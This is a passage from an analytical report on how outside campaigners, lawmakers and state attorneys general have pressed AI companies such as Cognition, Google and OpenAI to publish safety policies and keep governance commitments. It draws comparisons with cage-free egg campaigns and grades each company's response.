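# What makes AI companies respond to outside campaigners: a comparison of the pressures

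## What outside campaigners can threaten or offer an AI company

A corporate campaign is an organised effort by outsiders to make a named company adopt a specific change, which campaigners call the ask. Environmental groups have run such campaigns against timber firms and banks, and animal-welfare groups have run them against restaurants and food producers. In June 2024 Tyler Johnston, who had worked at The Humane League, one of those animal-welfare groups, announced a nonprofit called The Midas Project that would try the method on AI companies.

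Johnston (2024), in *Announcing The Midas Project*, described the risks of AI as partly a market failure. Developers are racing, so even the cautious ones cut corners. The public would like the industry to slow down but can't easily express that through what it buys. Johnston thought regulation was the most promising remedy but was coming too slowly. In the meantime, public advocacy could expose the companies furthest behind on safety, beginning with Cognition, a startup that sells an autonomous coding agent, and press them to catch up with the rest of the industry.

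A reader commenting under *Announcing The Midas Project* asked what the "key leverage points to get these companies to listen" were. The reader guessed that AI companies probably worry far more than food companies do about losing staff to competitors, probably worry about regulation too, and care much less about public image. Campaigns, the reader concluded, should therefore concentrate on employees and regulators, then investors, and the general public last. The reader also doubted that campaigns could move companies that sell to other businesses, as Cognition seemed to. These were only "quick thoughts", in the reader's words, but the campaigns of 2024 to 2026 tested this order of priorities.

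Johnston agreed with much of this but disputed the part about business customers, replying that animal-welfare groups had done best with foodservice providers, the contractors that feed hospitals and universities. Such a contractor has few customers, each worth a lot, so it has good reason to fear that one university will move a multi-million-dollar contract to a competitor with higher welfare standards. The university cares about the hens because its students do. On this view, public opinion reaches companies that sell to businesses through their customers. Johnston also cited a count from the tracking site Chicken Watch of 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, and the reader gave up the objection. However, some of those manufacturers sell to shoppers under their own brands. The count also covers only promises, and Johnston's announcement leaves open how many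 food companies will keep them.

Pressuring a company through its customers has a longer history outside animal welfare. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, recount how the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, got the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests. Ordinary people had little contact with Boise Cascade, so the group first targeted the copy-shop chain Kinko's and the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's, which had brands to protect. Boise Cascade gave way once all three had promised to stop selling old-growth products, because it stood to lose part of its market. An equivalent campaign in AI would start with the hospitals, banks or software firms that license a model.

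### Six ways into a company's decisions

A lever is a person or institution the company depends on, through which campaigners can make refusing worse for the company or agreeing better. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (Wehner, 2025) lists levers for AI developers but uses the word more loosely. It includes joining a company and building safety tools for it, though neither puts anyone under pressure. Wehner spent a day on the list and did not try to measure which levers work best. It is a useful inventory, and most of the levers an outside campaign can reach fall under six headings.

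Customers can easily switch to another AI company because competing products are similar. A single subscriber has little influence, but a firm such as Cursor, which sends a large volume of coding work to other companies' models, could make strong demands. So could a government that writes safety requirements into its defence contracts.

Employees have scarce skills and can leave. Anthropic hired much of OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making models behave as people intend, and Wehner thinks this hurt OpenAI's public image. Campaigners can also reach staff indirectly, since people care what their friends and families think of their work.

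Regulators and courts can compel a company to act, and legislators can pass laws requiring testing or disclosure. A lawsuit can cost the company money, delay a release and make internal documents public, even if the plaintiff loses.

Investors can attach conditions to capital that developers need, but most people don't have enough money to do this. OpenAI was reportedly valued at $500 billion in 2025, and campaigners could not then buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic on a stock exchange. Investors may also want different things from campaigners. SoftBank made funding for OpenAI conditional on a change in the company's governance, and OpenAI responded by trying to become a for-profit.

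When a competitor releases a stronger model, it becomes harder for other AI companies to delay their own, and when a competitor agrees to campaigners' demands, it becomes easier for others to follow. Baron and Diermeier give an example from banking. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending to damaging projects, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the group's next two targets, and urge them to do the same. Citigroup had taken on a cost that its competitors had not, so it stood to gain if they took it on too.

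Reputation works largely through the other five pressures, and the commenter's ranking looks too simple here. McDonnell and colleagues found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the target's campaign contributions, Congress invited its representatives less often, and government agencies awarded it fewer contracts. Brayden King studied 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found, according to the Kellogg School of Management's summary, that the target's share price fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement and, if the boycott lasted, by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. The price fell even where consumers kept buying as before. A company could therefore be indifferent to public opinion and still have to respond to what officials and shareholders do about it. It is uncertain how far these results apply to a privately held AI developer,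 which has no daily share price.

### When conceding is the cheaper choice

Whatever lever campaigners choose, the company has to compare two costs. Let p be the chance that the threat materialises, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of conceding. The company concedes when

p × L > C

The cost C includes the money a company spends to make the change. It also includes competitive pressure, which is the speed or revenue the company gives up while rivals that do not make the change keep theirs.

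To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a campaign creates a 20% chance that a company will lose $50 million in contracts, an expected loss of $10 million. If the campaign asks for a published safety policy that costs $2 million to write and carry out, the company saves $8 million on average by agreeing. If it asks the company to delay a new model, at a cost of $1 billion, the expected loss is only a hundredth of the cost of agreeing. Even a certain loss of $50 million would be only a twentieth of that cost. But suppose $995 million of the cost is business that would go to rivals during the delay. If the rivals delay for the same period, the company keeps that business, the cost drops to $5 million, and the original 20% threat is enough. This is the attraction of a conditional commitment, a promise to act if named rivals do the same.

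Baron and Diermeier work out a fuller version, in which the campaigner can offer a reward r as well as threaten a harm h. A company that earns π₀ under its current practice and π₁ after meeting the demand will accept if

π₁ + r ≥ π₀ − h

Rearranged, the condition is r + h ≥ π₀ − π₁, so the reward and the harm together must at least equal the profit given up. If the campaigner has only a probability s of raising the money to deliver either one, the left side shrinks to s(r + h). With no reward, this is the simple rule again, with s in place of p, h in place of L and the lost profit in place of C. In the model, the campaigner raises the demand until the company is just willing to accept it, which means the size of the demand should match the size of the threat.

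The model also explains why campaigners threaten far more than they praise. A campaigner has to carry out a threat only if the company refuses, so it can make a large threat against a company that will probably agree and seldom have to follow through. It has to deliver a reward whenever the company agrees, which takes more work. A seal of approval, for example, needs continual auditing. The Rainforest Action Network also doubted that its praise did a company any good at all.

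Praise also matters because the threatened loss, L, gives a company a reason to concede only if conceding avoids it. If the attacks will continue whatever the company does, it gains nothing by agreeing. Johnston made this point about a campaign whose advertisements quoted AI executives' own warnings of catastrophe, which may teach executives to stop giving warnings. Mercy For Animals, by contrast, publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for its promise on chicken welfare, which it could do without thinking that one promise was enough. Even a campaigner who keeps such bargains cannot bind other groups, so another group may still target a company that has settled.

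The value of p depends on who makes the threat. The Rainforest Action Network planned for each campaign to take three to five years and cost $1 million a year. The Midas Project ran on less than $25,000 in its first months. Johnston wrote on its fundraising page that a campaign probably needs a critical mass before companies take the reputational threat seriously.

AI and eggs differ most in C. A restaurant chain that switches to cage-free eggs pays a known percentage more for one ingredient. Nobody can put an upper limit on what a developer might lose by falling behind in AI, and if that loss is large enough, no ordinary campaign will outweigh it. The race may also raise L. Johnston has argued that a company close to a valuable goal has more to lose from an accident, which could drive away investors and staff and bring scrutiny, but did not claim to know which effect is larger. Demands that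 don't slow a company down, such as disclosure, should therefore be much easier to win than demands that do.

These cost comparisons leave out the people making the decision. Some executives concede because someone has persuaded them, and Johnston thinks this is more likely in AI than elsewhere, because many of the industry's leaders worried about its dangers before most people did. Conviction can also lead a decision-maker to resist. In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio applied a similar cost model, which Joseph Luders had developed from the American civil rights movement, to Northern Ireland in 1968. The model predicts that a target will give in if it faces high disruption costs and low concession costs, and resist if the reverse is true. If both costs are high, it should waver between token concessions, negotiation and repression. William Craig, the minister of home affairs,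 faced heavy pressure from both civil rights marchers and loyalists, so he should have wavered. Instead he resisted throughout, lost his post over it and went on resisting. One stubborn person may matter even more in a company than in a government, because corporations leave decisions to a few senior managers (King 2011).

### Grading the response and finding its cause

A concession is a change the company makes toward what campaigners ask for. Concessions vary a good deal in value, so this report compares them using a four-step response grade. The examples below assume that campaigners want the company to test new models for dangerous abilities before release.

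| Response grade | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | It leaves the campaigners' emails unanswered |
| 1 | Makes a statement only | It declares that it takes testing seriously |
| 2 | Voluntarily changes a policy, product or contract | It publishes a testing policy and follows it |
| 3 | Accepts, or has imposed on it, a legally enforceable obligation | A statute, court order or settlement requires the tests |

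The line between grades 1 and 2 needs the most care. McDonnell and King show in *Keeping Up Appearances* that boycotted companies increase their socially responsible activity to repair their image. If that activity doesn't change the practice that the campaigners objected to, it earns at most a 1, even if it is real and expensive. A grade of 2 is for a promise the company can take back, although Johnston sees some reasons why it may not: a retreat looks hypocritical to staff and regulators, new teams and procedures are hard to dismantle, and a company that has advertised its safety practices might be liable for deception if it drops them. The grade measures how binding a change is, not how valuable it is, so an enforceable duty to do something trivial still scores 3.

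Showing that a campaign caused a change is harder than grading the change, because several pressures usually arrive together. When the Rainforest Action Network targeted Ford, at least three other environmental groups were already campaigning against the company. The big banks gave in to the same network after three years of financial scandal, and a Wall Street Journal columnist attributed this to the scandals, which had left the banks without the credibility to fight back. King (2008) found a similar pattern among boycotted companies. Those that conceded tended to have attracted heavy media attention, and companies were especially likely to concede if their reputation and sales had already been falling. A boycott of such a company may get credit for a change that would have happened anyway.

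Companies have reason to deny that they yielded to pressure, because activists look for targets that are likely to yield, and admitting it invites the next demand. The denial may sometimes be honest. Kinko's decided that the network's demands fitted its existing environmental policy, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would have acted on that policy without the campaign.

Successful campaigns are also better recorded than failed ones, because campaigners announce their victories and a campaign that nobody noticed seldom gets a write-up. King's sample of 133 boycotts includes only those that at least one of five national newspapers covered. Activists' preference for responsive targets inflates the success rate further. A few successes are missing too. Lowe's, for example, agreed to stop selling old-growth timber before the network had run any advertisements against it.

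Turner and De Fazio deal with the problem by process-tracing, which means putting events in sequence and reading private papers to learn what the decision-makers thought they were responding to. They had cabinet minutes from 1968. AI companies do not publish such records, but lawsuits sometimes make them public, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did with the company's emails. The evidence is therefore likely to be best where the pressure came through a court, and this could make courts look more effective than they are. For a campaign that relied on publicity, such as The Midas Project's against Cognition, the record consists mostly of dates and public statements.

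## Campaigns for published safety policies: Cognition in 2024, Google in 2025

Publishing a safety policy is a small concession for an AI developer, so if embarrassment alone can move these companies, it should work here. The Midas Project tried it against Cognition in 2024, and PauseAI, a group that wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, tried it against Google in 2025. Neither campaign had significant support from customers, courts or investors. The animal-welfare campaigns that Johnston set out to copy had much more, which affects how relevant their success is to AI.

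### The cage-free egg campaigns

Battery cages hold laying hens so tightly that the birds cannot flap their wings. US advocates spent about a decade contacting food companies privately before the large public campaigns of 2015 and 2016. *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Bollard, 2017) describes their method. Bollard worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given $3 million to the four groups that did most of the work, so the account is informed but hardly neutral.

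The groups got to know decision-makers at large food companies and identified those who already favoured reform. Every year they held sessions, some lasting days, to help buyers plan a switch. They also filed shareholder proposals thanking companies for earlier welfare promises, hoping managers would come to see their firm as one that cared about animals. If a company refused to change or to meet, the advocates tried to arrange one more conversation, in which they described the campaign they were about to launch. Many companies signed then, before the campaign became public.

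Companies that held out faced petitions, comments on their Facebook pages and videos of the hens in their supply chains. Bollard thought the videos worked especially well because people felt deceived by the much kinder picture companies had given them. Activists protected their credibility by following through, with street protests outside shops and restaurants, calls to managers and billboards around the company's headquarters. A few stubborn companies faced television advertisements, or letters from Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling.

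The groups also agreed for the first time to push a single demand. Before that, a company might hear different demands from several organisations. The groups worked through the industry one sector at a time, starting with catering contractors, then fast-food chains, manufacturers and grocers. Each company that signed made its direct competitors look worse for refusing.

By April 2017 the campaigns had won pledges from more than 200 US companies, including all 25 of the largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that these pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or roughly 70% of the non-organic flock, up from less than 5%. Worldwide, more than 2,700 companies had made such pledges by 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* (2025). Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect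 9 to 120 years of chicken life* estimates that each dollar charities spent on cage-free and meat-chicken campaigns between 2005 and 2018 will affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life through the commitments won. The estimate doesn't measure how much those lives improved, but even the low end is impressive. Johnston called the cage-free campaigns one of the most cost-effective things the animal movement had ever done.

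Reputation was not the only cause of the pledges, however. California voters effectively banned battery cages in 2008, and the legislature extended the ban in 2010 to all eggs sold in the state. Both rules took effect on 1 January 2015, the year in which the big pledges began, so any national chain with shops in California had to find cage-free suppliers anyway. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that peaks in commitments do not prove that outreach caused them, because legislation could account for some of the rise. Ten US states have restricted battery cages or the sale of eggs from them, and the European Union banned the barest kind of cage from 2012. Bollard was confident that the pledges would not have happened without the advocates, but chose not to argue the point in detail.

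The share of promises companies kept depends on whether one counts only those that had come due. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reported that companies had fulfilled 92% of the commitments due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. The figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the groups that won the pledges. That is a very good rate for voluntary promises, but it excludes most companies' pledges, which were due in 2025. With seven months of 2025 left, a little over 1,400 of the 2,700 companies, about half, had fulfilled their commitments.

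Several of the largest companies had already retreated from their cage-free pledges by then. Walmart went first, blaming its customers and suppliers, and Kroger followed. Target waited until it could point to bird flu and high egg prices. Albertsons and Marriott kept publishing progress figures but quietly took down the promise to reach 100%. Even these companies had moved a long way, since each appeared to sell or use at least 25% cage-free eggs, though Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this might be mainly because seven states barred them from selling any other kind. Nationally, 45% of hens were cage-free in 2025, compared with about 13% a decade earlier.

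The deadline has passed, and the record is still mixed. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) credits Hershey, Danone and Campbell's with reaching 100%, and lists Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood among the companies that removed their policies. The gaps are widest in Asia. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release that LiveNews.co.nz carried in November, names ten multinationals that promised cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed that they met the promise in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels comply, but none in Greater China do. Unilever is at 100% in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7%, for 2023, and it has said it will end its commitment to reach 100% globally. Companies have kept these promises best where laws apply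 and where campaigners are strongest.

Surprisingly little money was at stake in the retreats. In 2025 a dozen cage-free eggs cost US producers 19 cents more than a dozen caged ones. Shoppers paid a much larger premium. At a Target in Chicago, the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $4.69 and the cheapest caged dozen $2.99. In Michigan, where the law forbids the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. So the supermarkets probably had more to lose from giving up the premium than from the cost of the eggs. Signing had cost even less, because a company that promised in 2015 or 2016 to change by 2025 got good publicity immediately and postponed almost all of the cost.

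It would also be hard to sue over a broken pledge. In the comments under the newsletter, one reader asked whether Target's 2016 commitment was legally binding. Another replied that it probably wasn't, because nobody had given Target anything in exchange and the commitment applied only "pending available supply", which is vague. Such pledges were grade 2 concessions, and about half of them had held or been completed by the last spring before the deadline. The state bans rank higher, at grade 3, but they are not permanent either, and Arizona's governor delayed that state's ban by seven years.

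### The Midas Project and Cognition

Cognition started in late 2023, and by June 2024 investors valued it at $2 billion. Its product, Devin, could browse the web, write code and run that code with little supervision. Johnston complained that Cognition had told the public almost nothing about what it did to prevent misuse or accidents. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, on 13 June, Johnston called on the company to release an evaluation-based safety policy like those most leading developers had published or promised. Such a policy, often called a safety framework, sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

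The Midas Project emailed Cognition to ask about risk assessment, and Cognition did not reply. The group had no friendly insiders to call and no years of buyers' meetings to build on, so it went public almost at once.

A reader asked why the campaign had targeted Cognition, which mostly built on other companies' models, rather than the developers that train large models. Johnston largely agreed that those developers mattered more, but argued that a group with no record and few supporters would do better to start with an opponent it could beat, since the resources needed to move a company probably grow with its size. Johnston thought Cognition was a good target because it made risky systems, was well behind on safety, and was too small to ignore a campaign. Animal groups had grown the same way, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's, though Johnston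 thought AI left less time for this.

The plan was reasonable, but its last condition turned out to be false, or at least the campaign never met it. The group asked supporters to sign a petition, share the campaign on Twitter, and email or call specific people. Its organising platform had around 60 users. Johnston was the only full-time employee, and the budget of under $25,000 also had to pay for a petition against OpenAI, a joint campaign on political deepfakes and a tool that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies. The four cage-free groups had received 120 times as much from one funder. Some institutions were reluctant to help because the work was adversarial and might bring them legal or reputational trouble. Other readers thought the group should name its staff and funders on its website, since a campaign that demands openness from a company can expect to be asked for it too.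 Johnston answered that legal filings would disclose the funding and that individual contributors might need protecting.

Cognition published the first version of its *Acceptable Use Policy* on 4 September 2024, 83 days after the launch, and Johnston counted this as a result of the campaign. The policy sets rules for customers, who may not use Devin to write malware, run phishing attacks or break into computer systems. Cognition may monitor what customers do and suspend their accounts, and it encourages them to have a person review the code that Devin produces. Some of this addresses misuse, which was part of what worried Johnston. But the policy contains no promise that Cognition will test its own products, which the campaign had asked for.

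By the standard set out earlier, the policy earns a grade of 1. It is a real document that Cognition can enforce against its users, but the practice the campaigners objected to did not change. The AI Agent Index, a public index compiled by researchers, seems to reflect much the same view. Its *Devin* entry lists safety policies as "Unknown" and safety evaluations as "None", even though it mentions a model that OpenAI first released after the policy came out.

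It is also doubtful that the campaign produced even this much. Nearly every company that sells access to an AI system has an acceptable use policy. Cognition's is part of its terms of service, and a startup with a growing list of business customers would have needed one eventually. The timing fits routine legal work as well as it fits Johnston's account, and Cognition has published nothing that would settle the matter.

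The Midas Project was candid about this when it asked donors for another $119,000 at the end of the year. Johnston wrote that the campaign had not yet been strong enough and that the group had no strong record of changing how AI companies govern themselves or evaluate risk. Johnston blamed the poor result on the group's lack of critical mass, and also wrote that the work could do harm by polarising staff at AI companies and putting them off safety concerns altogether.

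That claim is convenient for a small group raising money, because the group can blame any failure on being below the threshold. Johnston did accept that it could fail, and wrote that the group would consider closing or changing its strategy if it saw no clear impact. The cage-free campaigns give the claim some support. Their biggest wins, including Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons, came within months of the Open Philanthropy grants in early 2016, which let the groups run more and larger campaigns at once.

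But Bollard placed the turning point earlier, at McDonald's pledge in September 2015, and admitted that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable after the early pledges. If that is right, the number of companies that had signed mattered more than the size of the campaign groups. AI developers had already made similar early pledges. In May 2024, a month before the Cognition campaign began, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Cognition was not among them, and it did not follow them even though it could see that most of the leading developers had made the promise.

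Customers are probably the better explanation. They gave the campaigns against caterers much of their force, but nobody has described a business that threatened to drop Devin over missing evaluations, and the 2024 campaign had no means of finding one. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026) puts the company's value at more than $26 billion, thirteen times the figure at the campaign's launch, and its annualised revenue at $492 million. Cognition therefore no longer meets Johnston's condition of being too small to ignore a petition. But its *More Devins in More Places* now lists Citi, Goldman Sachs, Santander, the US Army and the US Navy among its users. Banks and armed forces have their own rules on the software they buy, so a campaign that persuaded one of them could threaten Cognition with far more than The Midas Project did.

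Cognition has kept the policy. It added a note on other companies' usage rules in November 2025 and extended the policy to all its products in January 2026. The current version still contains nothing about tests that Cognition runs on its own systems.

### Google and the missing report

Cognition had never promised to publish anything, but Google had done so twice. In July 2023 it joined other developers in voluntary commitments at the White House, which included public reports on the safety of major new models. In May 2024 it signed the Seoul commitments, which required a framework by February 2025 and some openness about whether governments or other outsiders took part in testing. Campaigners could therefore accuse Google of breaking its word, which is easier for the public to grasp than a failure to meet industry practice. Animal groups now make the same accusation against Walmart and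 Unilever.

Scorecards had laid the groundwork. When the Seoul deadline arrived, Johnston published a report card on the companies' frameworks, warned readers not to take the grades too seriously, and concluded that both compliance and quality were much worse than hoped. The frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave Google DeepMind a C- in its AI Safety Index, behind OpenAI with a C and Anthropic with a C+, the highest grade given. Such comparisons cost little to produce and give journalists something to report, but they carry no penalty, and a company can tolerate a C- when it ranks in the middle and its competitors also score poorly.

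Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer summarises how it tested a model and what it found. Google said the release was experimental and that the card would come once the model was generally available. This did not satisfy critics, because the public could already use the model, and TechCrunch and Fortune both reported the omission in early April. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a card of about six pages. Outside experts complained that it was too thin to show what Google had tested. A fuller account of the evaluations followed on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

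PauseAI's campaign came later. Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, was also a PauseAI volunteer and board member in 2024. On 30 June about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's offices in London and put the company on mock trial, with a judge and a jury, for breaking its promises. On 29 August PauseAI released an open letter signed by 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital-rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

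The letter was more precise than the protest. Its signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, so that calling it "experimental" would not delay the duty to report. They also wanted a fixed timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and the names of the government bodies and independent testers involved in each release, with dates. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models. The reply did not include a new definition or a timetable.

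So the protest and the letter got a grade of 1. They could not have prompted the model card or the fuller evaluation, because Google had published both two months before the protest. The press coverage in April is a more likely cause. Google had said it would wait for general availability, which came in June, but it published the card in mid-April. Embarrassment is the most obvious explanation for the earlier date, although Google may simply have finished the document.

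The next major release looks more like a success for the campaign. In November 2025 Google launched Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on how the model had fared under the company's safety framework, which was close to what the parliamentarians had asked for. But two legal changes in the meantime make the campaign's effect hard to measure.

### The same demand in law

In July 2025, the European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different purposes. Developers can use the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model before placing it on the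 market. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only as far as these are necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, so the AI Office may learn a good deal that campaigners never see.

Google signed, though it complained that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed too. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta was still bound by the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose them on these developers. That legal obligation gave the Code much stronger backing than Johnston had when writing to Cognition.

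California's law, SB 53, comes closer to what the campaigners wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the day they deploy a new model covered by the law, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A violation can cost up to $1 million. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, the state's attorney general could have acted on a 22-day delay in publishing the report.

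A million dollars is very little to Google. The law helps more by reducing competitive pressure, because every large developer has the same duty, just as every supermarket in Michigan can sell only one kind of egg. It also helped that most of the companies affected had already written frameworks, so legislators were asking them to keep doing what they had said they would do. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

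SB 53 largely lets each company decide what its framework says. A developer can comply by writing a modest framework and following it, while promising more brings more legal risk. This could encourage vaguer promises, and vagueness was already Johnston's main complaint in February 2025. So although the law gets a grade of 3, it may achieve less than a detailed voluntary policy would.

The first public dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, was about wording of this kind. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated as high risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had broken the law by not putting them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the passage ambiguous and said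 the safeguards were required only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods.

Whoever was right about that passage, the dispute shows how the law changed The Midas Project's position. In 2024 it had asked a company to write a policy, and the company responded with rules for customers. Less than two years later it could compare a sentence in a company's policy with what the company had done, and make an allegation that the company's lawyers had to answer. It still couldn't force an outcome, because only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties. But it no longer needed many supporters to get a reply, which suggests that critical mass matters less once campaigners can point to an enforceable rule.

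Cognition probably falls outside the law. Its annualised revenue in May 2026 was just short of the $500 million threshold, and the computing threshold excludes companies that mostly adapt models trained by others. Cognition now has its own model, SWE-1.6, but has given no sign of training on anything near that scale. The Midas Project chose Cognition because it was small enough to be swayed by a campaign, but the company's size also means that California law probably doesn't require it to publish a policy.

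The grades for these efforts are below. SB 53 and the EU Code appear for comparison, since neither was a concession to the London protest.

| Campaign or law | Lever | Delay | Response grade | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free egg pledges | Reputation and customers, with state bans behind them | Up to ten years between pledge and deadline | 2 | Widely kept in North America and Europe, with retreats by several large companies; weak in Asia |
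| The Midas Project against Cognition | Reputation | 83 days to an acceptable use policy | 1 | Policy still in force; no commitment in it to evaluate Cognition's own products |
| Press criticism of Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reputation | 22 days from release to a short model card, 34 to a fuller evaluation | 2, if the criticism hastened publication | Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch |
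| PauseAI's protest and the parliamentarians' letter | Reputation, with a hint of legislators | Same-day reply to the letter | 1 | No public definition of deployment or fixed timetable in Google's reply |
| EU Code of Practice | Regulators | Published July 2025 | 3, through the AI Act | Meta outside the Code but still subject to the Act |
| SB 53 | Legislators and the state attorney general | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | 3 | In force; The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of a breach, which OpenAI denies |

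## OpenAI's plan to drop nonprofit control, 2024 to 2026

In 2025, Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who now enforces SB 53, had much more leverage over OpenAI than that law's penalties give him. The company wanted to reorganise so that its charitable parent no longer controlled it, and investors had made more than $20 billion conditional on a reorganisation. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could ask a court to block the reorganisation.

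### Why two state officials could block the plan

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors accepted a cap on their profits, and anything above the cap would go to the charity.

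State attorneys general supervise charities because a charity has no owners who could sue if its directors gave its property away. The subsidiary was this charity's most valuable asset, so the directors could not simply hand over control of it. OpenAI had its headquarters in San Francisco, and California's law covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states. OpenAI had incorporated in Delaware, so Jennings also had a say.

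Investors, by contrast, pressed OpenAI to restructure. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into the company, reportedly on terms that let them ask for the money back if it had not restructured within two years. The next round, which the Japanese group SoftBank led in March 2025, was for up to $40 billion. Under SoftBank's terms, the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

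These deadlines probably strengthened the attorneys general, because a lawsuit that lasted past 31 December 2025 could cost OpenAI $20 billion even if the state eventually lost. Investors mainly wanted ordinary shares, uncapped returns and a route to a stock market listing, and they could have all three while the charity kept the right to appoint directors. In the earlier cost comparison, the investors' deadline raised L, the loss if the threat materialised, but did little to raise C, the cost of conceding on control.

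### From the December plan to the October agreements

OpenAI announced its plan on 27 December 2024. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run all of OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would hold a minority stake, reportedly worth about $30 billion, and would fund health care, education and science.

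The plan already had opponents. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, had asked Bonta in early 2024 to review OpenAI's status as a nonprofit. It wrote again after Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company for abandoning its mission. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's controlling interest, and OpenAI refused. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the charity's board special voting powers, which would help it fend off a hostile bid.

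Two groups of campaigners with different demands approached the attorneys general that April. The first, a coalition of more than fifty foundations, unions and civic organisations later called EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Bonta on 10 April, according to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the coalition asked Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the charity's assets, and to make OpenAI transfer that value to independent nonprofits. The coalition put the value at up to $300 billion. California had a precedent for such a transfer. When the health insurer Blue Cross gave up its charitable status there in the 1990s, two large health foundations received the value.

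The second group, Not For Private Gain, wrote to both attorneys general later in the month. One of its organisers was Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. Other former employees signed the letter, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. This group wanted the charity to keep control of the business and was less concerned with where the money went.

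On 5 May OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan, ending the charity's control of the business. The business would still become a PBC and the profit caps would still go. Board chair Bret Taylor said the board had decided to keep the charity in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general.

OpenAI kept defending the rest of its plan. In a letter to Bonta that month, obtained by the journalist Garrison Lovely, the company attacked its critics and said that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of its unusual governance. This was a real problem for a company that needed tens of billions of dollars. But a charity that can overrule investors for the sake of its mission will always deter some of them, so their reluctance could also support the campaigners' case for keeping that control. On 12 May, Not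 For Private Gain sent the attorneys general a second letter with its remaining objections.

The talks lasted until the autumn. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the deal on 10 and 13 October. Its memorandum of understanding with Bonta is dated 27 October. Jennings published a matching statement of no objection the next day, when OpenAI completed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two documents.

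Some of these were things Bonta wanted for the state. In the first item of the memorandum, OpenAI promises to keep the headquarters of both the charity and the PBC in California, which had little to do with the campaigners' complaints. The memorandum's preamble dwells on jobs and tax revenue. In September the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives were discussing a move out of California if regulators blocked them.

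### What the agreements require on safety

The PBC's directors may weigh profit against the mission on most matters, as any PBC's directors would. But on safety and security, its certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

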